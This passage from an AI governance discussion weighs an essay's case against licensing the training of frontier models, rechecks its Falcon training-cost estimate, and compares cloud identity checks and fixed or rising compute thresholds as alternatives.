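Licensing would let only approved organisations train the most powerful models. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that this would protect the few companies already able to train them and give those companies more influence over policy. It adds that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that because training costs are falling, licensing could delay the spread of any given capability by a few years at most. As evidence, it estimates that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost less than $1 million to train.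 That figure depends on a low rental price for chips. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, which comes to $0.8 million at the lowest hourly rate the essay quotes and $2.3 million at the highest.

The essay favours having academics, companies and non-profit organisations develop and test advanced models alongside the large laboratories. That would answer the concern about concentration, but more organisations would then have to handle dangerous capabilities safely. Pilz and colleagues discuss a lighter form of control, in which cloud companies check their largest customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. This adds little to an honest developer's costs compared with a licence.

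If governments require licences, how they set the threshold will affect who has to apply. With a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 57 newly covered models in 2027 and 2028, many from developers well behind the leaders. A threshold that rises with the largest training run would cover about 15 models a year and exempt smaller developers. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous once larger models exist, so a rising threshold would eventually exempt models that had needed a licence for good reason.
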